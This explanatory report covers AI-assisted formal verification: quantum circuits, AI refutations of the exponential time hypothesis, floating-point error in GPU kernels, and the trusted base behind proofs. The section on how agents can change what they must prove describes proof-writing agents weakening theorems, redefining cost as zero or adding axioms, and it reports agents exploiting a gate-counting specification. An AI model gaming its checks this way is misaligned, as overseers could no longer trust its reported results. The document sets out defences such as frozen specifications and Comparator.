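The baselines are also calculated, since nobody can run those circuits either. The team calculated the fusion baseline using the formula and parameters from a 2024 study. It used published estimates for the other two, but first improved them with later techniques. Without that step, the reductions for those two would have appeared to be about 11-fold and 5-fold.

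Hydrogen fusion fuel ignites only if it absorbs enough energy from the alpha particles that fusion produces. The circuit simulates one alpha particle and 218 electrons moving among 216 fixed protons. Its precondition allows only electron states that obey the Pauli exclusion principle, under which a point in space can hold at most two electrons, with opposite spins. The agents found a circuit that handles one or two electrons at a point correctly and three or more incorrectly, and proved that three never occur. This was the main reason the circuit needs 12.8 times fewer steps, although each step uses 1.42 times as many T gates. The circuit would have failed a test on arbitrary states, even though it is correct on every allowed input.

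The second circuit, for photochemistry, simulates a molecule with 47 nuclei and 187 electrons for one femtosecond. To match the baseline, the specification required correct results from every starting state, including physically impossible ones, so the agents couldn't rely on the exclusion principle. The finished circuit contains more than 3.3 million rotations whose angles nobody has calculated. The Lean proof shows that suitable angles exist and puts an upper bound on the number of gates they need. Someone would have to calculate the angles with a known method before running the program, as they would for the baseline.

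The third circuit estimates energy levels of a short-lived form of a cytochrome P450, one of the enzymes that break down most medicines. If the specification had covered only the lowest energy, a circuit with no gates could have passed by always returning that value. The team therefore required the same circuit to work for every energy level within a range 100 times as wide as the permitted error, which no constant answer can do.

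All three circuits still need far more operations than early quantum computers will be able to run. The fusion circuit uses about 10^11 T gates in a single run, and a full calculation takes 500 runs. The proved operation counts don't account for error correction or the physical layout of the qubits, so they don't predict a running time on any particular machine.

The agents also improved quantum search, in which a program looks for marked items in a list of N and can make several queries at once. Their programs reduce the rounds of queries needed by a factor of up to 1.22 for finding one item and up to 2.57 for finding them all. The theorems establishing these results hold for all sufficiently large N, so they describe how the number of rounds grows with N rather than the exact number at a particular size.

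### What 2^o(n) means

The central claim about two October 2026 algorithms for ordinary computers is also a growth rate. The algorithms solve *3-SAT*, the SAT problem with three conditions in each clause. Brute force tries all 2^n assignments of the n variables.

An algorithm runs in 2^o(n) time if its running time is at most 2^f(n) for some function f where f(n)/n approaches zero as n grows. For example, 2^√n qualifies, but 2^(n/100) doesn't because the ratio stays at 1/100. If the exponential time hypothesis is true, 3-SAT has no such algorithm, because there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time.

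AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the hypothesis. According to *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic's model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, and wrote 14 million tokens in the process. Both algorithms count all the satisfying assignments, which is harder than finding out whether one exists. Their running times are bounded by

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))),

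where O hides a constant factor. If that constant were 1, which is far too optimistic, and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent per variable would fall like this:

| n | Exponent divided by n |
|---|---|
| 2^16 | 1 |
| 2^64 | 0.75 |
| 2^256 | 0.50 |
| 2^1024 | 0.31 |

The ratio does approach zero, but extremely slowly.

### How Anthropic's algorithm works

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains that the method first turns the formula into a network of K nodes in which every pair shares a short string of bits. Each node has a table with a number for every setting of the bits it shares. For each setting of all the strings, the method multiplies the matching numbers from every table. The sum of these products over all settings is the number of satisfying assignments.

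With three nodes, this is a matrix problem. If each shared string has N possible values, the tables are N-by-N matrices A, B and C, and the answer is the sum of the diagonal entries of ABC. Trying every setting takes about N^3 steps, and fast matrix multiplication takes fewer. With four nodes, trying every setting takes N^6 steps. Two standard kinds of method take at least N^4, and one round of the new technique takes about N^3.93.

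The technique uses the requirement that two nodes agree on the string they share. It rewrites a group of these requirements as an exact sum of simpler terms, some with minus signs. For each term, the tables can be combined in an order that takes little computation. The algorithm merges groups of nodes term by term, then applies the same technique to the smaller network.

Each extra level of this recursion squares the number of nodes, K, and divides the exponent per shared bit by √2. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log K). Larger formulas allow a larger K, which produces the √(log n) in the bound. The log log n comes from an earlier step that reduces the number of clauses.

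### Why small runs can't confirm the growth rate

Timings at a finite set of sizes are consistent with many growth rates. An algorithm could look fast up to n = 1,000 and take 2^(n/1000) time beyond that, or it could look as slow as brute force until n is very large and only then improve.

The version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best bound uses the exhaustive search that Szeider identified on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. An experiment at any feasible size would therefore measure only that search.

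Majdoddin estimates how large a formula must be before the proved bound for Anthropic's algorithm beats the best earlier algorithms. For counting solutions to formulas with as many clauses as variables, the threshold is about 2^33,858 clauses. Several proved improvements reduce it to about 2^420, which is still far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, the improved estimate is 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Majdoddin also estimates that no algorithm built on the same general plan can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

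So no version is practical. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that none will ever beat the method used in today's SAT solvers.

The theoretical consequences are also narrower than they may seem. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, argue that a weaker hypothesis remains plausible. It rules out running times such as 2^(n^0.99), which for large n are far below the new bounds. If that hypothesis is true, the brute-force references for many hard problems still have no replacement that is fast on all large inputs.

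### What Lean checked, and the simpler proofs

The theorem must cover the algorithm's running time as well as its correctness, because brute force also gives the right answer. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than the one in OpenAI's paper. Szeider examined the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a bound that is still 2^o(n). Anthropic also formalized its result in Lean.

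Running times are harder to formalize than gate counts, which only require adding up the gates in a list. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a program that combines strings of bits with two elementary operations. Its running time is obviously reasonable, so a paper wouldn't discuss it. In Lean, someone has to prove that the running time is reasonable for a precise model of a computer, which is very laborious.

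People soon found proofs that are easier to read. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted theirs within days, aiming for simplicity instead of the best bound. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary refutation, which *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes it as simpler than the first two. With these proofs, mathematicians can understand and check the result without relying on Lean.

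### From small cases to every n

Mathematicians have a similar problem when a search finds a pattern that holds for every n they can test. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) uses AlphaEvolve on several such questions, including one about Latin squares. A *Latin square* is an n-by-n grid in which each of n symbols appears once in every row and column.

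Each row is a reordering of the symbols. Its sign is +1 if an even number of swaps puts the symbols in order and −1 if an odd number does. Columns get signs in the same way, and the sign of the square is the product of all 2n row and column signs.

Both Latin squares of size 2 and all 576 of size 4 have sign +1, but 306,892,800 of the 812,851,200 squares of size 6 have sign −1. Someone who checked only sizes 2 and 4 could wrongly guess that the sign is +1 for every even n.

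A short argument shows that there are equally many positive and negative squares for every odd n. Swapping the first two rows of a square exchanges their signs, so the product of the row signs stays the same. The swap also flips the sign of each of the n columns, which reverses the sign of the whole square because n is odd. Repeating the swap restores the original, so each positive square is paired with exactly one negative square.

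When n is even, the flips cancel and the argument fails. The *Alon–Tarsi conjecture* is that the numbers of positive and negative squares differ for every even n. Mathematicians have proved it whenever n is one more or one less than an odd prime, which covers every even n up to 24 but not 26.

Bérczi had AlphaEvolve look for a more elaborate rule that changes small parts of a square and pairs most squares with others of the opposite sign. The evaluator required that applying a rule twice restore the original square in every test case. Among the rules that passed, it favoured those that reversed the sign most often. A good rule would leave only a small set of unpaired squares, and a proof that their signs don't cancel would prove the conjecture. Bérczi presents the results as conjectures and explicit algorithms, not proofs.

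To turn such a rule into a theorem, someone would have to state it for general n. They would also have to prove that it always produces a valid Latin square, that applying it twice restores the original, that it reverses the sign of every paired square, and that the leftover signs don't cancel. AlphaEvolve's tests help people choose which rule to try to prove.

Georgiev and colleagues completed the whole process for Kakeya sets in three dimensions, with a general formula and a Lean proof.

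Checking small cases is enough by itself to prove a general result only when a separate theorem establishes how many cases to check, as TensorRight's does for the number of axes. No such theorem is known for Latin squares, so settling n = 26 by computer would not settle n = 34, the next size that the existing proofs do not cover.

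## Rounding error that grows with input size

Many of the kernel proofs described so far treat decimals as exact. Real kernels use *floating-point* arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The usual 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, and two common 16-bit formats, fp16 and bfloat16, keep 11 and 8. If x and y are two stored numbers, and the result is neither too large nor too small for the format, the computer's version of x + y is

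(x + y)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u.

Here u is the *unit roundoff*, which is 2^−24 (about 0.00000006) for 32-bit numbers and 2^−11 (about 0.0005) for fp16. A single rounding error rarely matters, but a sum of a million terms can contain nearly a million of them.

### Where a sum of ones stops

Suppose a kernel adds up ones in fp16, one at a time. The format can hold every whole number up to 2,048, so the total is exact until then. Above 2,048, neighbouring numbers are 2 apart. The next total should be 2,049, which is halfway between 2,048 and 2,050. The standard rule for ties picks the number whose last stored binary digit is 0, which is 2,048, so the total stays there however many more ones the kernel adds. The kernel correctly returns 1,024 for 1,024 ones, but it returns 2,048 for 4,096 ones.

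Mikaitis and Woolfenden (2026) analyse this effect, called *stagnation*, in *Analysis and Detection of Stagnation in Floating-Point Summation*. A sum of ones stops growing at 256 in bfloat16 and at 16,777,216 in the 32-bit format. If the reference is too slow to add more than a million terms, differential testing will never reach the 32-bit limit. If the reference adds in the same order and format as the candidate, both sums stop growing at the same number and the test passes.

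The order of addition can change the answer. In fp16, 2,048 + 1 + 1 comes to 2,048 from left to right, but 2,048 + (1 + 1) comes to 2,050. Two programs can therefore implement the same formula correctly and still disagree. *Pairwise summation* adds neighbouring terms in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, until one sum remains. For 4,096 ones, it adds ones to ones, then twos to twos, and finally 2,048 to 2,048, so every step is exact.

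Stagnation is easy to miss with random inputs centred on zero, because the positive and negative terms keep the total small. *A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees* (2026) reports that when 8,192 positive terms were added one at a time, 66.6% of the additions in fp16 and 95.8% in bfloat16 returned one of their two inputs unchanged. Pairwise summation had almost no stagnation.

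Mikaitis and Woolfenden list other remedies. A program can keep the total in a wider format, add terms of similar size together, or use *compensated summation*, which estimates what each addition rounded off and adds it back later. With *stochastic rounding*, the computer rounds 2,049 up half the time and down half the time, so the total is right on average.

### How fast the error can grow

Each term in a sum passes through a chain of additions, and each addition multiplies it by some factor 1 + δ. If the longest chain has h additions, the error in the total is at most about

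h × u × (|x_1| + … + |x_n|).

When a program adds terms one at a time, the first term goes through all n − 1 additions, so h = n − 1. In pairwise summation, h is only log₂ n, rounded up. Hallman and Ipsen (2022), in *Precision-aware Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation*, prove the bound with an extra factor of (1 + u)^h, which is close to 1 unless h is very large. For 32-bit numbers, the worst-case errors as a share of |x_1| + … + |x_n| are:

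| Terms | One at a time | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.006% | 0.00006% |
| 32,768 | 0.2% | 0.00009% |
| 1,048,576 | 6.7% | 0.0001% |

Actual errors are usually much smaller. If roundings go up about as often as down, they partly cancel, and the likely error grows with the square root of h. Shah and Shrestha based one of their tolerances on this rule. But Shi (2026) points out in *Beyond atol and rtol* that the assumption fails for arrays of identical values, because their rounding errors repeat. In the fp16 sum of ones, every addition loses exactly 1 once the total reaches 2,048.

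### One tolerance cannot fit every size

A fixed tolerance can reject a correct kernel on a long sum. Martínez and Sorensen tried their textbook matrix multiplication on a KernelBench task in which each output is the sum of 1,048,576 products. Its output differed from PyTorch's by up to 53.5, and it failed. With compensated summation, the difference fell to about 0.03 and the kernel passed.

The figures fit outputs near 262,144 much better than the order-one outputs the paper describes. That is the expected value if the entries are uniform between 0 and 1, and neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near it are about 0.03 apart. If so, the failing kernel was off by only about 0.02%, but the tolerance of 0.0001 allowed only 0.01%, a difference of about 26.

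The same tolerance was far too loose for KernelBench's softmax task, where it accepted a kernel that returned only zeros. Loosening it further to allow for long sums would let more faults through. Covering the worst-case rounding error in a sum of a million positive terms takes a relative tolerance of about 7%. That tolerance would accept a kernel that skips 70 terms in a sum of 1,024 equal ones.

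The right tolerance also depends on the input values. If large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the rounding error can be bigger than the answer. Shi looked at a bfloat16 kernel that computes gradients for RMSNorm, an operation that rescales each row of an array. Correct versions needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs and 0.125 on rows of very small values, a 20-fold difference.

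Developers often respond to false alarms by loosening the test. In the histories of 11 kernel libraries, Shi estimates that they loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One vLLM test allowed an error of 0.5, and it missed a wrong memory offset that corrupted outputs. (It also checked only part of the output.)

Sometimes the reference is the less accurate program. For one RMSNorm gradient, the kernel returned 0.00146484 and a 64-bit calculation gave 0.00146491, but PyTorch's bfloat16 version gave 0.0018158, which is 24% too high. The kernel therefore fails a comparison with the bfloat16 result at PyTorch's usual tolerance.

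Shi built a tool, numoracle, that calculates a separate tolerance for each output number. The tester writes the reference and marks the number format at every step. The tool then runs the reference in 64-bit arithmetic and tracks how much error each rounding could add. On one GPU it caught 116 of 124 deliberate faults, while four sets of fixed tolerances caught between 59 and 83. It raised no false alarms in the main tests, which included 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two GPUs. Its normal mode assumes that rounding errors average out, and a stricter mode drops that assumption. In both modes, the reference still has to run at full size.

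### The weaker guarantee of fast matrix multiplication

In ordinary matrix multiplication, the error in an output entry depends only on the row of A and the column of B that produce it. Strassen's method combines entries from across both matrices, so its error bound depends on the largest entry in each. *Fast matrix multiplication is stable* proves bounds of this weaker kind for a wide class of fast algorithms.

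The earlier example of Strassen's method in 32-bit arithmetic shows the difference. Because b22 was 100,000,000, an output entry that should have been 1 came out as 0. An error of 1 is tiny compared with 100,000,000, so the result satisfies the weaker bound even though that entry is completely wrong.

This matters when entries differ greatly in size and the small outputs are important, for example when a matrix combines measurements in different units. Rescaling can help. In the example, dividing B's second row by 100,000,000 and multiplying A's second column by the same number leaves the exact product unchanged. Then b22 is 1 and a12 is still 0, so Strassen's formula gives the correct value, 1. Ballard and colleagues study this kind of scaling in *Improving the numerical stability of fast matrix multiplication* (2015) and argue that the loss of accuracy is not prohibitive in typical practical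 use.

Rounding error also grows with matrix size, because a sum such as a11 + a22 can be twice as large as the larger entry, and every further level of recursion can double it again. A program can limit this growth by switching to ordinary multiplication after a few levels. The error also depends on the scheme. *Numerical stability and tensor nuclear norm* (2022) reports experiments in which Strassen's original method was more accurate than Winograd's variant, which also uses seven products.

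### Four standards of correctness

Because correct programs can round differently, a team has to decide what a candidate must match:

| Standard | What it guarantees | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Equality over the real numbers | the formula is right on every input covered | allows any amount of rounding error |
| Bit-for-bit equality | the output is identical to the reference's | keeps the reference's rounding error and rejects harmless reordering |
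| Closeness to a higher-precision result | the error is small on the inputs tested | covers no other inputs or sizes |
| A proved error bound | the error stays below a stated limit on every allowed input | the limit may be too high to be useful |

Martínez and Sorensen's two matrix kernels satisfy the same specification over the real numbers, but their differences are 53.5 and 0.03. A test that required bit-for-bit equality with the less accurate kernel would reject the more accurate one.

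*TorchLean* (2026), a Lean library for neural networks, has two models of floating-point arithmetic. One reproduces 32-bit arithmetic exactly, including NaN and infinity, and supports bit-level proofs. The other calculates each operation on real numbers and then rounds the result, which makes it easier to combine the errors of single steps into a bound for a whole network.

### Kernels that are correct only over the real numbers

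In October 2026, *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, by Browne, Lee and Salvi, applied the bit-for-bit standard to AI-written kernels. The system works as follows:

1. One fixed program translates the PyTorch reference into a TorchLean specification.
2. An AI agent writes a CUDA kernel, with annotations about which threads may use which memory.
3. A second fixed program translates the kernel into Lean as an ordinary sequential program.
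4. An SMT solver tries to prove that the kernel and the specification give the same 32-bit results. If it fails, another agent tries to complete the proof.
5. VerCors checks the kernel for memory errors and data races. If either check fails, the first agent receives the error messages and tries again, up to five times.

On 30 KernelBench tasks, Claude Opus 5 produced kernels with equivalence proofs for all 30, but only 22 passed both checks. GPT-5.6 Terra produced 18 equivalence proofs, and 11 of its kernels passed both checks.

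The system rejected several kernels that a proof over the real numbers would have accepted. One was a ReLU that replaced x with 0 only if x < 0. Floating-point arithmetic has a negative zero, which is not less than zero, so for an input of −0 the kernel returned −0 where the reference returned +0. Opus 5 eventually corrected the kernel.

A softmax kernel had a more serious fault, because it found the largest number in each row with a CUDA function that ignores NaN, while the reference passes NaN on. GPT-5.6 Terra made this mistake in all five attempts. In a third case, the model used CUDA's faster, approximate exponential function instead of the standard one.

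Browne and colleagues treat e^x as an unknown function in their proofs and require both programs to apply it to the same values. The result holds however the GPU calculates e^x, as long as the reference uses the same function. But the prover can't use the rule e^x e^y = e^(x+y), which rounding can break. Online softmax depends on that rule, so this method couldn't prove it identical to ordinary softmax.

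Proving that a kernel matches its specification bit for bit also doesn't prevent stagnation, in which a running sum gets so large that rounding discards each new term. For matrix multiplication, the specification includes the order of addition. If it adds terms one at a time, the running sum in a matching kernel will stop growing at the same point as in the specification.

### TensorLean's two-part proof

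TensorLean limits the rounding error itself. As Sutter describes it, the developer states a tolerance in the specification, and the proof splits the total error into two parts:

|output − specification| ≤ |exact kernel − specification| + |output − exact kernel|,

where "exact kernel" means what the kernel would return if it never rounded. TensorLean proves that the first part is zero. It then finds a separate bound for the second part, the rounding error, and combines the two.

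For example, a kernel might add 1,024 numbers between 0 and 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, with a tolerance of 0.001. The summation bound limits the rounding error to about 0.0006 for pairwise addition, which is enough for a proof. For one-at-a-time addition the limit is about 0.06, so that kernel would need a better argument, even though its real error is probably much smaller. If either kernel skipped a term, the first part would no longer be zero, and the proof would fail however small the term was. An ordinary test with the same tolerance could miss the omission.

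### Whether exact arithmetic is enough

LARK's proofs cover only exact arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues treat a kernel's rounded constant for log₂ e as the exact number, and its approximate instructions as exact operations. This is defensible in machine learning, where people deliberately use 16-bit formats and accept some noise in return for speed. Rounding rules also vary for reasons other than mistakes. Martínez and Sorensen tested five AI-written matrix kernels that failed at a tolerance of 0.0001 only because the GPU rounded their inputs to fewer digits by default. All five passed once the researchers turned that setting off.

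For many kernels, the rounding error in the sum is negligible. If a kernel adds 4,096 positive terms one at a time in 32-bit arithmetic, the worst-case error is 0.024%, while rounding the finished total to bfloat16 can add 0.4%. An exact-arithmetic proof leaves out little that matters here, and it still catches wrong indices, missing terms and the wrong formulas RACER found, whose errors were below the usual tolerances.

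The proof is not enough for a kernel that keeps a 16-bit total, because it would accept 2,048 as the sum of 4,096 ones. It does not cover NaN and infinity, which accounted for most of the tolerance-free failures in Shah and Shrestha's audit. Numerical faults also occur in production code, and Sutter lists 13 among TensorLean's 38 bugs.

An exact-arithmetic proof for every size should therefore come with a rounding bound for the largest size in use. We can calculate h × u from the order of addition and the number format, without running the reference. A test with a known answer can add some evidence at full size. If A and B are n-by-n matrices of ones, every entry of their product should be n. A kernel that adds the products one at a time to an fp16 total will fail this test at n = 4,096.

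## What a proof or check still takes on trust

A kernel with a valid exact-arithmetic proof can still return 2,048 for a sum of 4,096 ones, because the GPU rounds and the proof assumes that it doesn't. Every verification result depends on assumptions like this. Together they form the *trusted base*, everything that must be right for the result to mean what it says. For a proved program, it has five main parts:

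- The specification expresses what people wanted.
- The checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The formal model of the hardware matches the real machine.
- The formal version of the program matches the code that runs.
- The inputs in use meet the conditions that the theorem assumes.

### Specifications that accept wrong programs

Suppose someone specifies sorting as "the output is in order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no items out of order. It is also extremely fast, so a search for fast programs would favour it.

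Adding conditions helps, but it is easy to stop too early. Take the input 2, 0, 2 and consider every possible output of up to three items, each of them 0, 1 or 2. There are 40 such outputs, and only 0, 2, 2 is right:

| Specification | Outputs accepted |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | 20 |
| It also has the same length as the input | 10 |
| It also contains the same values | 2 |
| It also contains each value the same number of times | 1 |

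The third version still accepts 0, 0, 2.

A claim about cost can also be too weak. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit that swaps two qubits using three gates of a certain type. An agent might prove that its circuit swaps the qubits, then offer 3 = 1 + 1 + 1 as proof of the gate count. The equation is true but has nothing to do with the circuit, which could contain a hundred gates. Their framework requires the correctness claim and the cost claim to refer to the same run of the same program.

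A theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports this in a problem about repeating sequences. The formal version required N to be the shortest shift after which a sequence matches itself, but it counted a shift of 0 as a shorter one. Every sequence matches itself after a shift of 0, so no sequence met the condition, and any conclusion followed. For each kernel in their GPU proofs, Koska and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a second theorem that constructs a concrete launch meeting the conditions.

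### Bugs in checkers

Lean's core checker has had soundness bugs, as de Moura reported, but the software around it can fail too. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, "apply?", a command that searches for useful lemmas, could report success when the core checker had never accepted a finished theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs, relied on this bug. Another Lean command, "native_decide", checks whether a statement is true by running compiled code, so its users must also trust the compiler. Known compiler bugs have allowed people to prove false statements this way.

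SMT solvers are larger than a proof assistant's core and usually haven't been proved correct themselves. Alive2's developers found six bugs in Z3 that could lead to wrong verdicts. The bit-for-bit kernel proofs in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* depend on trusting the SMT solver's result, although the rest of the argument is in Lean.

### Mistakes in the model of the machine

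Zhang and colleagues, who developed LARK, mistakenly defined a GPU instruction as e^x in their GPU model, when it actually computes an approximate value of 2^x. Under that definition, a softmax kernel that used the instruction directly in place of e^x could have had a valid proof and still given wrong answers. They caught the mistake before using the definition by comparing it with a real GPU on random inputs.

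A model that ignores rounding can fail in less obvious ways. Differential privacy protects people in a dataset by adding random noise to published statistics. The usual mathematics treats the noise as a real number, but a computer rounds it, so it can take only certain values. According to a talk from Lean (2026), an attack by Ilya Mironov exploited floating-point arithmetic to break the protection. SampCert, a noise generator with more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof, draws its noise from whole numbers instead. Amazon uses it in a data-sharing product.

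### Between the formal program and the running code

A proof about a formal version of a program applies to the real program only if the two match. SampCert's developers convert the verified Lean code into its deployed form with their own tool, so they must trust that tool instead of Lean's compiler. TorchLean's *Pure specifications for CUDA float32 kernels* warns that Lean can't prove facts about compiled CUDA code directly, so users must trust the compiler settings, Nvidia's libraries and the hardware. For example, a setting that substitutes faster, approximate functions could invalidate a bit-for-bit proof without any change to the source code.

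CompCert, a verified C compiler, had bugs in code its proof didn't cover and in a processor model the proof relied on. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and co-authors compiled randomly generated C programs with it and found cases where it silently produced wrong code. These came from the unproved front end, which translated C into the form the proof covered. They also found that CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor put no limit on a number that has to fit in 16 bits, so the compiler could generate an invalid instruction, which the assembler rejected. After CompCert's developers fixed these problems, about six processor-years of testing found no more wrong code. The same tests found many bugs in the middle stages of other compilers, which CompCert's proof covered in its own case.

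### Conditions on the inputs

LARK's theorems assume that a kernel's input and output arrays don't overlap. Suppose a kernel computes b[i] = a[i] + a[i + 1], with one thread for each i, and a caller saves memory by passing the same array as both a and b. One thread may then overwrite a number before a neighbouring thread has read it. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this call.

Failures of this type are common in verified software. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and co-authors examined three verified distributed systems, which coordinate work across several computers, and found 16 bugs. Most came from wrong assumptions at the boundary between verified and unverified code. Ordinary testing can help find such bugs, and the team built a toolkit that could detect 13 of the 16 automatically.

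### How agents can change what they have to prove

An agent that writes proofs can usually edit the files it works with. If a theorem states that two programs agree on every list, the agent could restrict it to empty lists. It could also leave the theorem alone and change a definition so that "cost" is always 0, or add the conclusion as an axiom. Lean would correctly accept the resulting proof each time, because the proof does establish the altered statement.

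Shirobokov and colleagues kept the specification of each quantum problem out of the agents' reach. They fixed it in one version of the code before the search began. An external verifier then rebuilt each submission in a clean environment and compared it with the frozen specification using Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers. A submission passed only if it met three conditions:

1. The theorems matched the frozen ones, and so did every definition they depended on, directly or indirectly.
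2. The proofs used only Lean's three standard axioms and had no gaps.
3. The theorem about resource use gave the cost that the agent had reported.

The clean environment matters because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean processes it. Lean's reference manual warns that a malicious file could compromise the user's computer, after which no further check can be trusted. It describes Comparator as the "gold standard" for protecting against malicious proofs.

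Comparator is part of the trusted base too. According to Lean's *Comparator* page, it relies on a program that isolates the submission, another that exports the proof, and optionally a second checker. Rute (2025), in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, called it "at best, a beta version" and urged people to test it harder.

The tool also can't check whether the frozen specification is a good one. When agents exploited the way gates were counted in a specification, their proofs were still valid under the specification as written, and the researchers had to revise it.

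### Fixing the assumptions before the kernel arrives

LARK is stricter, requiring people to settle nearly everything they take on trust before they see the kernel. This includes the GPU model, the meaning of each instruction, the PyTorch specification and the conditions on the inputs. Fixed code then generates the theorem from the task's list of inputs and outputs, so no agent writes it.

The order matters because a convenient assumption can make a faulty kernel provable. In the matrix multiplication with a missing barrier, an agent could have made the reasonable-sounding assumption that no thread overwrites a slab while another is reading it, and the rest of the proof might then have succeeded. Under LARK's rule, the absence of races is a property of the kernel, so it needs a proof. Fixed code normally generates that proof for Lean to check, and an agent works on it only where the generated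 proof is missing or fails.

Whoever writes the kernel may state which exact constant a rounded number represents and how many threads to launch. Lean can't check these two small hints, so LARK lists them in a report with its other assumptions. One of those assumptions is that a race-free kernel gives the same answer whatever order its threads run in, a published mathematical result that LARK relies on without a Lean proof.

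### How often formal statements are wrong

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for faulty statements in 13 versions of five widely used collections of Lean problems. They wrote programs to detect common mistakes, many of which come from Lean's conventions for arithmetic. For natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so the claim (a − b) + b = a is false when a is 2 and b is 3. Lean also defines 2/0 as 0.

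The programs produced 4,833 warnings on 10,318 problems. For 398 of the warnings, the computer could certify the fault, for example with a counterexample. Half of those 398 flag axioms or unfinished proofs in a single collection. Neither the 4,833 nor the 398 gives an error rate, because many problems appear in several versions and many warnings are false alarms.

The team also corrected by hand 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. When checking programs, this kind of fault leads to rejecting a correct candidate, which is inconvenient but not dangerous.

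A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because its proof looks like a success. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention an open problem from the mathematician Paul Erdős that the AI system Aristotle appeared to solve. The formal version was weaker than what Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. In another Erdős problem, someone had written m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0.

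The language model GPT-5.2 reviewed the statements of 92 problems with known labels. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. Newer models may do better. These collections contain mathematics problems rather than program specifications, so faults may be more or less common in software. But the same mistakes, such as a missing condition or a wrong variable, could appear in any specification.

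### A correct theorem and a different argument

A formal proof can also differ from the written proof that people think it confirms. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. It describes two mismatches in detail. In one, a written lemma bounds the derivatives of a solution using four more derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. In the other, the Lean proof establishes a different bound by a different method.

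They explain how this happens with a school-level example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false argument for the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. When asked to translate the argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. The model keeps revising until Lean accepts something, and no step compares the result with the original text.

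None of this casts doubt on the theorem that Lean checked, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. But someone who takes a lemma from the paper can't assume that Lean has checked it. Similarly, a Lean proof about one version of an algorithm doesn't verify a program written from the paper's description.

### Testing the specification with the slow reference

A reference that is too slow to test the candidate at full size can still test the specification on small inputs:

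1. Choose small inputs and confirm that they meet the specification's conditions.
2. Run the reference and confirm that the specification accepts its output.
3. Try other outputs and confirm that the specification rejects them.

If no input passes step 1, the conditions are impossible to meet, as with the repeating sequences. A failure in step 2 means either the specification or the reference is wrong. A failure in step 3 usually means the specification is too weak, unless the problem has several right answers.

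For sorting, there are 27 lists of three items with values 0, 1 and 2, and 40 possible outputs for each. A computer can run all 1,080 checks almost instantly, and they would expose all three weak specifications above.

Tests on small inputs are better evidence that a specification is correct than that a fast program is. A fast program may have a block length, a cutoff between methods or an integer that overflows, each of which can cause errors only above some input size, while a specification of sorting has none of these. The tests are still not a proof, and they can't reveal a misunderstanding that the reference and the specification share.

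LARK's developers use this method for their PyTorch specifications, which agents write and no proof covers. They evaluate each specification on random inputs and compare the results with PyTorch's. Browne and colleagues go further for their 30 KernelBench tasks by importing PyTorch's record of the operations in each reference and proving in Lean that this record has the same meaning as the specification.

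The slow function itself can sometimes serve as the specification, as it did for Ye and colleagues. A short reference that tries every possibility is often easier to trust than a logical formula.

### Does proof only move the problem?

A sceptic could say that a proof moves the risk of human error from the program to the specification. The faults in the Lean collections support this objection, since people made mistakes even though those statements are short.

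The usual reply is that people have less to review and need to review it only once. TensorLean's specifications, for example, are about 7% as long as the kernel source they cover. *Lean-QuantumAlg* measures how much a reviewer has to read for nine quantum algorithms. For an attack on the RSA-2048 encryption standard, a reviewer who already trusts the shared framework has to read 0.43% of about 193,000 lines, or roughly 830. A reviewer who doesn't trust it has to read 2.29%, or about 4,400 lines. Both percentages are small partly because the total includes library code that the proof doesn't use. A line of definitions may also take much longer to review than a line of ordinary code.

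For a single small program, the trusted part can be longer than the program. Koska and colleagues verified 454 instructions using a GPU model with 2,629 lines of definitions. The effort is worthwhile only if other people reuse the model. Adding CUDA support to LARK took up to 39 person-days, but that work applies to every later CUDA kernel within LARK's scope.

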